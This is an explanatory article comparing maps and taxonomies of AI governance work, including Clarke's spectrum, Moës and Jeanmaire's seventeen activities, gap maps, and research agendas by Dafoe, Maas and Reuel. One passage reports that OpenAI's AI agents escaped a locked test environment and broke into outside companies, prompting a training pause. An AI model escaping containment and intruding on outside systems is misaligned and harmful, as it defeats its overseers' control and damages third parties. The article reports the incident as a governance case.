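# Taxonomies of AI governance work and their use in coordination and theories of change

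## What these maps sort and what they are for

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, public and private, that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers the work of putting these in place, which includes research on risk, lobbying, drafting laws, writing technical standards, auditing companies and enforcing rules. People who do or fund this work have drawn many maps of the field, some of which sort activities, while others sort research questions, goals, policy instruments, legal documents or organisations.

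The definition above is close to one that Clarke (2022) borrowed from the funder Open Philanthropy for *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview of work motivated by AI's very long-term effects. Many companies use "AI governance" more narrowly, to mean the controls they place on their own AI systems.

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting things into them. A field map is a taxonomy filled in with real actors, projects or documents, so that a reader can see which category each belongs to. Readers learn nothing about the world from a taxonomy that hasn't been filled in, even if it is clear and complete.

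A field map shows several kinds of things. An actor is a person or body that takes part in governance, such as a ministry, an AI company or a think tank. A governance activity is a recurring kind of work, such as policy research, lobbying, standard-setting or enforcement. A governance pathway is a chain of activities through which an idea changes what AI developers do. For example, a research paper informs a recommendation, the recommendation leads to a statute, and the statute requires a company to run a test it did not run before. A policy instrument is a tool that a government or other body uses to try to change behaviour, such as a ban, a subsidy, a disclosure duty or a public testing service. A theory of change is an explicit account of how someone expects an action to lead to a result, including each step and the assumptions behind it.

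Actors, activities and instruments are easy to confuse. A single list under "testing" can include a government testing institute, which is an actor, testing itself, which is an activity, and a law that requires companies to submit to tests, which is an instrument. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) avoids this confusion by keeping actors and instruments in separate tables and linking each instrument to the body that issued it.

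### Why people want a shared map

The field has a reputation for being fragmented, partly because so many professions do the work. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from an association of privacy professionals, lists privacy, legal, security, IT, ethics and audit staff, among others. The rules also vary by place, and sometimes within one place. The twenty-jurisdiction study had to allow for several definitions of general-purpose AI inside a single jurisdiction. People also disagree about which risks matter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines co-authorship among researchers who work on AI safety (deceptive systems, existential risk) and on AI ethics (bias and other present harms), and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay inside one community or the other. Those are alignment researchers, not governance staff, so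 the figure is indirect evidence here. Still, it fits with *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which reviews both literatures and reports that papers in one field rarely discuss the other except in passing.

Advocates of shared maps claim that they help with this in several ways, including by orienting newcomers. Clarke wrote for people with little knowledge of the field, and a reader who was "very new to AI governance" commented that the post had helped a lot, though this is only one user's account.

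Such maps are said to help researchers avoid repeating one another and to show funders where money is short. Both claims come largely from outside AI, from organisations that make "evidence and gap maps". These are usually grids with interventions down the side and outcomes across the top, and each cell holds the studies that tested that intervention for that outcome. *Evidence gap maps*, a page by 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, says the maps show funders and researchers where to invest more and where they can avoid duplicating existing research. *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* goes further, presenting the maps as guides to setting priorities, making policy and allocating resources. Closer to AI, Porway's *A Taxonomy for AI / Data for Good* sorts over 600 charitable and public-interest initiatives by goal and strategy. He hoped this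 would help funders choose more strategically within what he calls a "fractured and disconnected space".

The remaining claim is that taxonomies give people who disagree a shared vocabulary. This benefit is modest, and probably the most believable of those claimed. Maas observes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that debates within and between the communities working on advanced AI often lack clarity over key terms. If everyone means the same thing by "enforcement", a critic can argue that there is too much or too little of it and a defender will understand the complaint, even if they disagree about AI.

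### One paper sorted five ways

A real example shows how much depends on the choice of categories. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. The paper argues that independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information should check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company.

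Clarke places AI governance work on a spectrum by activity. Strategy research looks for good high-level goals, tactics research looks for plans that would serve them, policy development turns plans into recommendations that policymakers can use, and advocacy and implementation follow. The auditing paper is mostly tactics research, but it moves into policy development where it recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It does not belong under enforcement, even though its subject is auditing. Brundage explained in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that AVERI wants to shape audit policy and standards and has no interest in conducting audits itself.

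Sorting by research question groups the paper with different work. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, divides the literature into work on the problems AI poses, the options for governing it, and concrete proposals, and the paper belongs in the third group. A finer scheme might put it under "how can outsiders verify what an AI company claims?", next to engineering work on giving auditors secure access to a model. A map of activities could place the paper and that engineering work far apart.

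Clarke lists three goals for an older plan of the same family, which proposes practices that would make developers' claims easier to verify. The goals are to demonstrate responsible behaviour, enable better oversight, and reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race with competitors. Brundage and colleagues add the goal of more confident investment and deployment. A foundation worried about catastrophe and an insurer who wants to price a policy could therefore both see the paper as serving their goals, and a map that allows only one goal per item would have to leave one of those goals out.

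Classifying the paper by instrument is harder than its title suggests. Brundage and colleagues say that, besides audits, the plan needs credible oversight of auditors, incentives for companies to take part, clear liability rules, and money for research and pilots. Almost any list of instruments would separate liability rules from research grants. The proposed audits would cover whole companies, including systems in internal use, information security and the way managers make safety decisions, so filing the paper under "model evaluation" would lose one of its main points.

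The remaining option is to sort *Frontier AI Auditing* by organisation. This is difficult because, although AVERI is the most obvious choice, the paper lists 28 numbered affiliations, including universities, a browser company, an underwriting company and "Independent". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists the paper with its own research, and the Alan Turing Institute has the preprint in its repository. A count of papers per organisation could therefore include it once or more than twenty times. The affiliations also do not show who endorses the argument, since a note on the first page says that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer.

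None of these placements is wrong. A student choosing a career probably wants the map of activities, while a legislator's aide drafting a bill wants the map of instruments. Problems arise when readers use a map for a purpose it wasn't made for.

### Why a blank cell is not yet a gap

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts institutions that pool AI resources and govern them collectively. Its forty-cell grid has five rows for resources (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, energy) and eight columns for governance functions from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, such as monitoring and graduated sanctions. A cell could be empty, such as the one for energy and graduated sanctions.

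The cell could be empty for at least four reasons, only some of which call for new work, and the map does not show which applies. The cell may be unimportant, because groups that share energy for computing are small and settle disputes by talking. It may be intractable, and people have tried to make such sanctions work and given up. The matter may be covered elsewhere, if electricity regulators already impose such penalties under a name that a search for AI institutions would miss. Or a scheme may exist but be missing from the data, for example because its rules are in Portuguese and the search was in English.

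A gap is a category that receives less work or coverage than a stated standard requires. The map shows how much work each category receives, but the standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the harm that people expect from neglect, the level that a comparable country has reached, or the judgement of a panel. When nobody states a standard, readers tend to assume that every cell should hold about as much as its neighbours. This is hard to defend, because the number of cells depends on how finely the map-maker divided the rows. Splitting one thinly filled row into three can create new blanks even though the work itself has not changed.

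Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, reviewed 145 such maps, two thirds of them in health research. For their own map of those maps, they took the rows from the studies they had found so that the grid would not end up "mainly empty, or full of uninformative gaps". They accept that their map therefore cannot show every potential gap.

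Fredlund and colleagues found that only about a third of the 145 studies mentioned gaps in the methods section. Most of those said only that the mapping process or the finished figure had revealed the gaps. Eight gave further detail. Three used the term "gap analysis", or something close to it, for three different procedures. Only one of the three described its procedure, a survey that asked groups of stakeholders where they thought the evidence was sufficient or missing. Fredlund and colleagues conclude that gaps are "constructed" and that stakeholders may differ over what counts as too little evidence. These studies come from a field with published guidance and shared software, and there is no reason to expect AI governance maps, many of them blog posts, to be more careful by default.

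White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, warn that a map made only of review articles shows gaps in synthesis, because the underlying studies may exist but not have been reviewed. The equivalent mistake in AI governance would be to chart think-tank reports and conclude that no regulator is working on a topic. White and colleagues also expect research commissioners to combine the map with their own knowledge of priorities. The George Institute's *Evidence Gap Maps* recommends a separate exercise to rank the gaps, such as a structured consultation with a panel of experts, since mapping often finds more gaps than anyone has the resources to fill.

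Even a cell with fifty papers can fall short of a standard if the topic matters enough. Maps also commonly show what evidence exists but not what it found, so the presence of fifty papers on audits would not establish that audits work. Saran and White (2018) stress this limit in *Evidence and gap maps*, and people who commission maps often misunderstand it.

Porway's taxonomy shows how these maps usually come to claim that a field has a gap. He reports a lack of organisations that tackle a social problem at scale, and says the field needs that kind of strategy. He may well be right, but he calls his database "nowhere near exhaustive", and the claim rests on his own view of what the field needs. A reader can accept it on the strength of his experience and his 30 or so interviews, but the blank space on the chart adds little evidence.

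### Four questions to ask of any map

1. What does the map sort, and by what rule? Porway sorted initiatives because he found it impossible to classify an organisation like Microsoft, which funds charities, publishes satellite imagery and offers cloud services to nonprofits. The unit also affects any count. The twenty-jurisdiction study gives each instrument one row, so a reader who only counted rows would take a country with ten short guidance notes to be busier than one with a single long statute.

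2. Would two people sort the same item alike? White and colleagues ask for categories that cover the whole scope without overlapping, a dictionary with an example for each label, and a trial run on 20 to 30 studies. They also want broad categories, and warn that stakeholders will press for narrow ones because they hope to see their own programme named. Two careful readers could easily split over whether the auditing paper is tactics research or policy development. If nobody has checked for such splits, a difference between two cells may only reflect who did the sorting.

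3. What does the map leave out? Language, region, date and type of document are the usual suspects, and Porway admits that his initiatives skew Western. Some maps omit quantities. Clarke commented under his own post that he would have liked to add the amount of effort going into each kind of work, and the biggest gaps, but had no time. Age is another omission: fewer than one in ten of the maps that Fredlund and colleagues reviewed came with a plan to update them.

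4. What decision has the map changed? A grant that a funder moved or a project that a researcher dropped would count. Praise and page views would not. Fredlund and colleagues found little research on how useful maps are to people making decisions, even in fields that have produced them for years. White and colleagues do record one clear case, in which UNICEF acted on the results of a large map of child welfare research. It commissioned another map, on violence against children.

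## Two maps of governance activities from 2022

Sam Clarke published a map of AI governance work in January 2022, with five categories on a line and a sixth beside it. Nicolas Moës and Caroline Jeanmaire published another in February, with seventeen categories. Both maps put the work in a rough order, from thinking about AI to changing what its developers do, and events that don't follow that order fit poorly on either map.

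### Clarke's spectrum

The line in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* starts with strategy research, the search for good high-level goals. Clarke splits this research into two kinds. Targeted strategy research investigates a question because its answer would help with another, known question. For example, an estimate of how much computing power the human brain uses might help someone predict when AI will be able to transform society. In exploratory strategy research, someone might study China's industrial policy because it will probably help with several important questions, without knowing yet which ones.

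Forecasting counts as governance work because it can change which goals make sense. If transformative AI is close, slowly growing a large field of experts looks like a poor plan. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors will matter and governance should concentrate on them. Clarke warns readers not to confuse strategy research with research on broad questions. Even a narrow study of how one type of language model improves with size can change which goals make sense.

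One of Clarke's examples of tactics research is a plan for a tool that would share out the benefits of AI, which would both weaken the incentive to race and reduce inequality. Policy development then means settling the exact request and its wording. Clarke stresses these details because a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocacy means deciding who should make the request, to whom and when, and then making it. Implementation is what civil servants or company staff do once someone with authority has agreed.

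The last three categories apply to companies as well as governments. A recommendation on how AI labs should publish risky research goes through development, advocacy and implementation just as a bill does.

Field-building sits off the line because it adds people or makes existing people more effective, rather than addressing the problem directly. It includes fellowships, introductory courses and research agendas. Clarke describes two models that field-builders might aim for. In the growth model, they recruit many people who share the field's concerns and have relevant skills. In the "metropolis" model, which he borrows from the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, they build dense links to policymakers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers, so that the field can draw on expertise it doesn't have. Clarke calls field-building the least explored kind of work in his post.

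He guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for very long-term impacts. A commenter pointed out that very few staff at one of the listed organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, worked on these issues for longtermist reasons, although the centre's reports were useful to people who did. A count of everyone doing the listed activities would have been much higher, so the estimate of 60 is not comparable with later headcounts that ignore motive.

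Clarke names three other ways to divide the field. The first is by type of intervention, such as proposing new policy tools or persuading governments to fund safety research. The second is by geographic hub, since groups in the San Francisco Bay Area worried more about misaligned AI, while those in Britain worried about a wider range of dangers. The third is by "theory of victory", a complete story of how humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI.

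### Seventeen activities on three pathways

Moës and Jeanmaire wanted a more detailed map. They drew on their own and their colleagues' experience in the EU, the US, France, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and on dealings with AI developers. They took their labels from policy and corporate work so that people outside effective altruism (the philanthropic movement for which they were writing) could use the map too. For each activity, they give a description, examples of actions and outputs, and the actors who typically do it.

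The activities combine into three pathways. In the longest, governments make binding laws and companies have to respond. For example, a law might require developers to test each new model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks.

1. Researchers who work on "macro strategy" argue that AI-assisted attacks deserve priority over other dangers.
2. An applied research team studies which abilities matter and how anyone could measure them.
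3. A think tank turns the findings into a recommendation for one particular country.
4. Advocates take the recommendation to lawmakers' staff, or run a public campaign.
5. The legislature passes a testing duty, after weighing the recommendation against many other political and economic pressures.
6. A regulator issues guidance on which models the duty covers and what companies must report.
7. A standards body specifies a test procedure in enough detail for engineers to follow.
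8. Inside the company, compliance staff interpret the standard, and the leadership decides whether to invest in test facilities or drop a product.
9. Quality assurance staff change their procedures, and managers of AI development schedule the tests. Their work leaves logs and documents that Moës and Jeanmaire call the "compliance trace". Moës later explained that he had wanted a broader term than "audit trail".
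10. Inspectors or auditors check the trace and can recommend or impose penalties.
11. Some years later, evaluators ask whether the duty made any difference, and their answer may feed into new recommendations.

That rule involves thirteen of the seventeen activities. The other four belong mainly to the pathways that don't require a law. In industry-wide self-governance, companies form a coalition, often in response to bad press or attention from regulators, and agree on a norm or propose a standard. Each company's compliance staff then interpret it much as they would a statute. In company self-governance, employees or investors unite behind a proposed change and press the leadership to adopt it. If the conflict becomes serious, the public relations department tries to manage outsiders' views and advises the leadership on how conceding would affect the brand.

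All three pathways run through the same offices inside the company, including corporate compliance and quality assurance. Moës and Jeanmaire rated their confidence in their own understanding of every activity as "high" or "low", and these two are among the five they rated "low". The others are industry norm building, coalition-building inside companies and policy evaluation. Few people who make such maps say where they are less sure, and more should. But these gaps in understanding make the map vaguest about the stage that determines whether rules change a developer's behaviour.

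They also named five areas that they had left unmapped, either because they knew too little or because the area seemed too specific:

- military and national security governance
- supply chain and trade governance, which covers export controls
- multilateral soft governance, such as the OECD's AI principles
- extralegal activity, such as code theft and the efforts of police to stop it
- academic governance, including grants and appointments

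The three pathways leave out trade, which has turned out to be a serious omission. In June 2023, *A summary of current work in AI governance*, another overview on the same forum, called the US restrictions on chip exports to China the most influential decision so far on who gets computing power for AI. Export controls later extended to AI models themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with the controls.

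### Fitting one map into the other

A commenter under Moës and Jeanmaire's post tried to sort the seventeen activities into Clarke's categories. The result is a crosswalk, a table that matches one taxonomy's categories to another's. In the version below, "government", "industry" and "company" stand for the three pathways.

| Activity | Pathways that use it | Confidence | Place on Clarke's spectrum |
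|---|---|---|---|
| Macro strategy research | Government, industry | High | Strategy and tactics research |
| Applied research | Government, industry | High | Strategy and tactics research |
| Designing policy recommendations | Government | High | Development |
| Advocating and lobbying | Government | High | Advocacy |
| Policymaking and lawmaking | Government | High | Implementation |
| Regulations and executive guidance | Government | High | Implementation |
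| Standards-setting | Government, industry | High | Development, implementation |
| Industry coalition building | Industry | High | Development, advocacy |
| Industry norm building | Industry, company | Low | Advocacy, implementation |
| Corporate compliance | All three | Low | Implementation |
| Coalition-building inside a company | Company | Low | Advocacy |
| Corporate governance | All three | High | Development, implementation |
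| Public relations | Company | High | Development, advocacy, implementation |
| Quality assurance | All three | Low | Implementation |
| AI development management | Government, industry | High | Implementation |
| Enforcement and verification | Government | High | Implementation |
| Policy evaluation | Government | Low | Development |

Five activities have to be split across Clarke's categories. Public relations falls under three of them, since communications staff tell executives how an action would look, argue for policies in public, and carry out the company's communications policy. Clarke's implementation category includes all or part of ten activities, from passing a statute to managing a team of engineers. The spectrum divides research finely but groups together most of what happens after advocacy. That suits an overview written for people who were mostly considering research careers,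 but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know why a law isn't working.

Both maps have two research categories, but even these don't match. Clarke separates research on high-level goals from research on the plans that serve them, while Moës and Jeanmaire separate big-picture research from work on a specific topic. The commenter preferred Clarke's division for deciding what to figure out first, because researchers need to know which high-level goals are good before they can choose lower-level ones, but can study a specific issue without first having a general theory.

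The table has no row for field-building. Moës and Jeanmaire considered including community-building and grant-making, but decided that this would stretch the usual meaning of AI governance too far.

The exercise also revealed possible omissions. The commenter suggested adding, among other things, government uses of policy besides enforcement, such as funding research or buying technology, and advocacy by outsiders, such as members of Congress who want a company to change its policy. Moës added most of the suggestions as examples under existing headings, but left out advocacy by outsiders because he thought lawmakers rarely lobbied companies. The commenter replied that this was less rare in the US, where members of Congress grill executives at hearings and hint at harsh legislation. Moës had been counting those hearings as part of law-making, since they also show other lawmakers that an issue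 matters.

Another commenter objected that the map also leaves out journalists and artists. It treats the press mainly as something that corporate communications teams try to influence, but news organisations have their own agendas, and investigative reporting can determine what policymakers discuss. Less directly, films and novels shape how the public and even developers imagine AI. The commenter wasn't sure how large these effects were, but thought they deserved at least a mention.

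Moës replied that he had not seen such actors influence AI governance much. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, had shifted opinion on AI only because lobbyists and advisers kept citing it to justify a change of position, he said. Many policymakers took it as evidence that Facebook was a bad company rather than as a lesson about AI. He added that indirect influence can backfire. *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book attacking the car industry, helped start the American consumer movement, but it also triggered a memorandum that, in his view, led business to capture much of US policymaking.

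The point about backfiring matters to someone choosing a career, but it is no reason to leave an actor off a map of who has influence. He also partly concedes the objection in his first point, because if lobbyists kept using a news story, the story itself had some influence.

### What a pipeline hides

Moës and Jeanmaire compare their pathways to a supply chain, in which each activity depends on earlier decisions. Michael Aird's *The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it* uses a similar image in a set of diagrams that run from research on existential risk to the implementation of policy. Unlike either of the 2022 maps, it also lists interventions that could help at particular steps. Aird allowed himself thirty minutes for it and warned that it made the process look simpler and more one-way than it is.

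Moës had not seen Aird's diagrams when he made his own, and found it reassuring that the steps matched almost exactly. The match is fairly weak evidence that the steps are right, because both men were writing for the same community and either could have learned the old idea that policy begins with research from many other sources. A better test would be to follow real policies through the steps. A commenter on Clarke's post asked for case studies of this kind, and doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation.

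The most obvious omission from a pipeline is feedback. Clarke says that insight sometimes flows "backwards", as when advocates learn that a proposal is politically hopeless and send it back to its designers. Moës and Jeanmaire draw one loop, from policy evaluation to new research and recommendations, but they note that some governments never evaluate their policies, while others use evaluation to attack rivals or justify a change they already wanted.

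A crisis can also start the process in the middle. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. On the map, that pause is corporate governance, but no law, standard, industry norm or staff campaign had led to it. Moës and Jeanmaire mention outside shocks in their text as a reason for companies to form coalitions, but their map has no box for shocks because a shock is not an activity.

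The company pathway can also include ideas that start inside companies. Moës and Jeanmaire give the example of employees who wanted a say in whether their firm took contracts from certain government customers. In the pathway, such an idea moves from employees to the leadership and then to compliance staff, with no route out of the company. In practice, company staff also publish research, give evidence and ask governments for things.

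### Three events from 2026

"Pacing the Frontier" is a short public letter that staff of the leading AI companies released on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to brake if necessary, not a pause, as The Decoder stresses in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

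The letter could fit three of the map's categories. Advocacy fits best, because the letter makes a request of Washington, and Moës and Jeanmaire list open letters among the outputs of advocacy. The letter also resembles coalition-building inside a company, since employees gathered support for an idea, and an industry coalition, since the signatories came from rival firms and, as Nolan reports, included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

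None of the three pathways describes the letter well, though. It began with company employees and was directed at government, whereas rules in the map go from government to companies. The map also shows employees and leadership as separate parties, with one pressing the other, but here a chief executive signed alongside his staff, and thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed the letter. The letter requested an international effort, which falls partly under multilateral governance, one of the areas left unmapped.

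According to Nolan, Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI used the same language in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the labs to work together, and said that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter is an example of lawmakers lobbying companies, a category Moës had left out as too rare, though one letter doesn't show that such lobbying is common.

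Illinois' audit law, SB 315, looks like an easier case because it belongs on the government pathway. The vote is law-making, the company's preparations are compliance, and the audit is verification. A pipeline suits this kind of case, and someone working on the law could use the map to see who has to act next.

An audit law fits the map less well in its details. Moës and Jeanmaire list only government agencies as enforcers, although they mention auditors when they describe the pathway. If the auditor is a private firm that the developer pays, somebody has to approve auditors and watch for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues made oversight of auditors a condition of their auditing plan, but no activity on the map covers it. The map also doesn't distinguish levels of government. All its American examples of law-making come from Congress, so it can't show a state acting where Congress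 hasn't, or a dispute between the two over who may regulate. Finally, the map puts standards first, but an audit law can take effect before anyone has agreed how to audit an AI developer, in which case the auditors have to write the standard as they go.

The third event is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

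Industry norm building fits best, since Moës and Jeanmaire define it as companies reaching a consensus that results, at best, in public commitments. They also allow for government teams that help start industry alliances. But in their industry pathway, companies set norms for one another while governments apply pressure in the background. A president who hosts the signing and appoints the overseer is doing something between applying pressure and making law. The accord is not executive guidance, because it doesn't interpret a legal duty.

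The external auditor is a bigger problem for the map. The map defines enforcement and verification as checking, after a public policy has come into force, whether developers' behaviour matches what the rule requires. Only the government pathway includes this step. The two self-governance pathways end inside the company, with nobody outside checking whether it kept its commitments. That may have been a fair description of voluntary commitments in 2022. But anyone who uses the map to look for missing work on the accord would find no place for the most useful question, which is who will check compliance.

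In all three cases, the individual activities hold up better than the pathways between them. Most of what happened fits one of the seventeen listed activities, though some of it fits two or three. The pathways fail because they run from government to company or within a company, while much of the influence in 2026 ran from company to government.

### How later maps differ

Later overviews used many of the same labels to classify different things. In November 2022, Peter Slattery proposed that the AI safety community consists mainly of four overlapping groups: strategy, governance, technical and movement building. People identify with these groups, so one person can belong to all four. Slattery was preparing a plan for movement building, described himself as a non-expert, and asked readers to correct him. He compared the groups to parts of the US government, with strategy as the executive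 branch and governance as the State Department.

Slattery lists strategy as a separate category alongside governance, while Clarke includes it within governance. A reader objected to Slattery's split, saying that governance people already thought about overall strategy, and preferred three groups: governance, alignment and field-building. Slattery answered that he was describing the community as it was, and that plenty of strategy work, such as forecasting AI progress from comparisons with the brain, wasn't governance. Clarke gives this kind of forecasting as an example of governance research. Counts of governance workers could therefore differ just because of the definition used.

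*A summary of current work in AI governance* keeps strategy and field-building but replaces the middle of Clarke's spectrum with two targets, industry and government, which makes it easy to see whom a project is trying to influence. Industry gets its own section because only half a dozen companies could train the most advanced models, so work with a few actors might affect the most important decisions. Standards are again hard to classify. The summary puts them under industry because companies do so much to write them, but acknowledges that they could have gone under government. Public campaigns, which Moës and Jeanmaire count as advocacy, go under field-building. A commenter complained that the summary entirely left out the voice of the people who have to live with these decisions, and wanted public deliberation to count as part of governance in its own right.

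Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, used layers instead of a pipeline. Its "Stack" arranges governance instruments by how detailed they are, with legislation in the middle and industry standards at the bottom, and links them to the actors who develop them. A stack doesn't require research to come first, so it can include a standard that is older than the law it supports. But it shows less of the work that comes before an instrument exists.

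*A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* is the widest of these maps and one of the most recent. It covers technical research as well as governance, and its author wanted to show how the different efforts link together. The author describes it as the product of six to twelve months of getting to know the subject, plus feedback from a few people with more expertise. Unlike the 2022 maps, it includes work that should be done as well as work that people are already doing. This makes it more of an argument about what safe AI requires, and a box on it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is doing that work.

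Newcomers concentrate in technical research and governance, and the Centre for the Governance of AI reported 1,300 applicants for its winter 2026 fellowship. The post suggests that the real shortages may be elsewhere, citing others' claims that the field lacks mentors, organisations, and staff who can manage and communicate. The author drew the map hoping that readers would use it to find such shortages, but has not tried to do so. In 2022, Moës and Jeanmaire similarly suggested using their map together with Clarke's to find neglected activities, but left the analysis for further research.

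## Maps of research questions

The two maps from 2022 show the kinds of work people do, but not the questions they are trying to answer. Clarke, for instance, separates strategy research from tactics research but does not list the open questions in each. Allan Dafoe, Matthijs Maas, and a group led by Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall have sorted the research questions.

### Dafoe's three clusters

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a research agenda for a subject that he said received "negligible" scholarly attention. He divided the questions into three clusters, which he explained by comparing them to the problem of building a new city.

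The *technical landscape* covers inputs and constraints, like the price and strength of steel in city planning. It includes how fast AI might improve, how to measure this, and how hard it is to make AI safe. *AI politics* covers actors with competing motives, like a city's developers, residents and businesses. Its topics include job losses, state repression, trade and arms races. *Ideal governance* is like the city's master plan. It covers the values people would want global institutions to serve, and how those institutions could work.

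Dafoe drew the clusters where he expected "the density of conversation" to be greatest, and thought that most research would touch more than one. Research on verification, for example, covers both whether outsiders can observe that an AI system is safe, which is a question about the technical landscape, and how rivals might use verification to escape a race, which is a question about politics. Judging whether a treaty would work requires answers to both.

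The headings also varied. In the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk for Stanford's security centre CISAC, the third cluster is "AI governance" and covers the available options as well as the ideal. Dafoe's slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) have a fourth heading, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term action. This was a sensible addition, because the 2018 clusters have no obvious place for work such as drafting next year's regulation.

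The agenda has 19 pages on the technical landscape, 14 on politics and four on ideal governance, according to its table of contents. These page counts don't show that ideal governance was the most neglected, since Dafoe warned that he might cover topics outside his expertise in less detail than they deserved. He also focused on extreme risks, for readers who already gave them priority, so the table of contents has no heading for discrimination by algorithms.

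Dafoe deliberately avoided telling the field what to work on first. He thought a vast range of work was worth doing and that people should specialise according to their interests and comparative advantage. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he similarly suggested that newcomers get a feel for the research landscape instead of looking for the most neglected problem. The agenda is therefore better for orientation than for finding gaps, and teachers have used it that way. The podcast episode *International Security and AI Ideal Governance sections of AI Governance* presents two parts of it as week 4 material for an introductory course.

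### Computing power in Maas's review

Five years later there was much more literature to sort. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* divides it into problems, options and proposals. These categories have a clearer order than Dafoe's clusters, because the proposals depend on some view of the problems and options.

One possible rule would require a licence to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power, or "compute". Part I, on problems, covers the facts this rule would depend on, such as how quickly developers' use of compute is growing, where companies make advanced chips, and who controls the chokepoints in the supply chain. Maas calls such facts "strategic parameters", meaning features of the world that largely determine which interventions could work. People who disagree about a parameter will often disagree about policy too. For example, a fixed limit looks less useful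 if better algorithms will soon let developers do much more with the same chips.

Part II covers who could impose the limit. Maas lists companies in the hardware supply chain as key actors, along with AI labs, governments and standards bodies. For each actor, he looks for "levers", or ways it can shape AI, and "pathways to influence", or ways others might get it to use those levers. For example, a chipmaker could refuse to sell to an unlicensed developer, and a government could push it to do so with an export law.

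The rule itself belongs in Part III, where Maas puts proposals for licensing, controls on AI inputs and pauses in development. A reader who looked only there would find the policy but miss most of the evidence for or against it.

Dafoe's agenda also splits the topic. It places compute in the technical landscape, as an input to AI progress along with talent, data and time, and places enforcement and control under politics. His technical concerns include a "hardware overhang", a large stock of existing chips that developers could put to new use after a breakthrough in algorithms. After such a breakthrough, a developer might build a far more capable model while staying under the licensing rule's limit.

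Maas included any research that helps answer questions about AI governance, whatever its motive, so his review extends to the history of nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops. Even so, he estimated that it captured "at best ~70%" of the work on many questions, and probably less, because much of the important work is unpublished. He also found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. The real imbalance may be smaller, since people who draft proposals for a ministry or a company often have reasons to keep them private.

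### A grid for technical problems

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrower area in more depth. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can identify where governments need to act, help them choose between policies, or make a policy enforceable. For example, policymakers have become keen on watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated, but it isn't clear that current methods would achieve what they want. The definition excludes research that only makes AI systems safer.

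The taxonomy has two axes. One consists of "capacities", the things people need to be able to do in order to govern AI. The other consists of "targets", the parts of AI development and use to which they apply those capacities. The four targets are:

- data, meaning the datasets that developers use to train and test AI systems
- compute, meaning the hardware and other computational resources needed to develop and run them
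- models and algorithms, including the software, the model's design and its learned parameters
- deployment, meaning real-world use and its effects

Four of the six capacities combine with each target to make 16 cells. The table gives their contents in shortened form.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment: evaluating systems and their effects | Finding problematic data; tools for large datasets; tracing behaviour to data | Specifying which chips matter; classifying workloads | Reliable evaluations; efficient evaluations; evaluations of agents | Effects on society |
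| Access: letting outsiders use systems and obtain information | Private access to datasets; protecting test data | Providing compute | Outside access to models | User logs and data |
| Verification: checking claims about systems | Training data | Chip location; workloads | Model properties; changing systems; proof of training | Verifiable audits; AI-generated content |
| Security: preventing unauthorised access, use or tampering | Extraction of training data | Hardware security; anti-tamper hardware; enforcing usage limits | Model theft; shared control; unlearning | Detecting attacks; models that resist modification; dual-use requests |

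The other two capacities apply to all the targets. "Operationalization" means turning principles and laws into technical procedures or standards, and "ecosystem monitoring" means studying how AI development and its impacts are changing.

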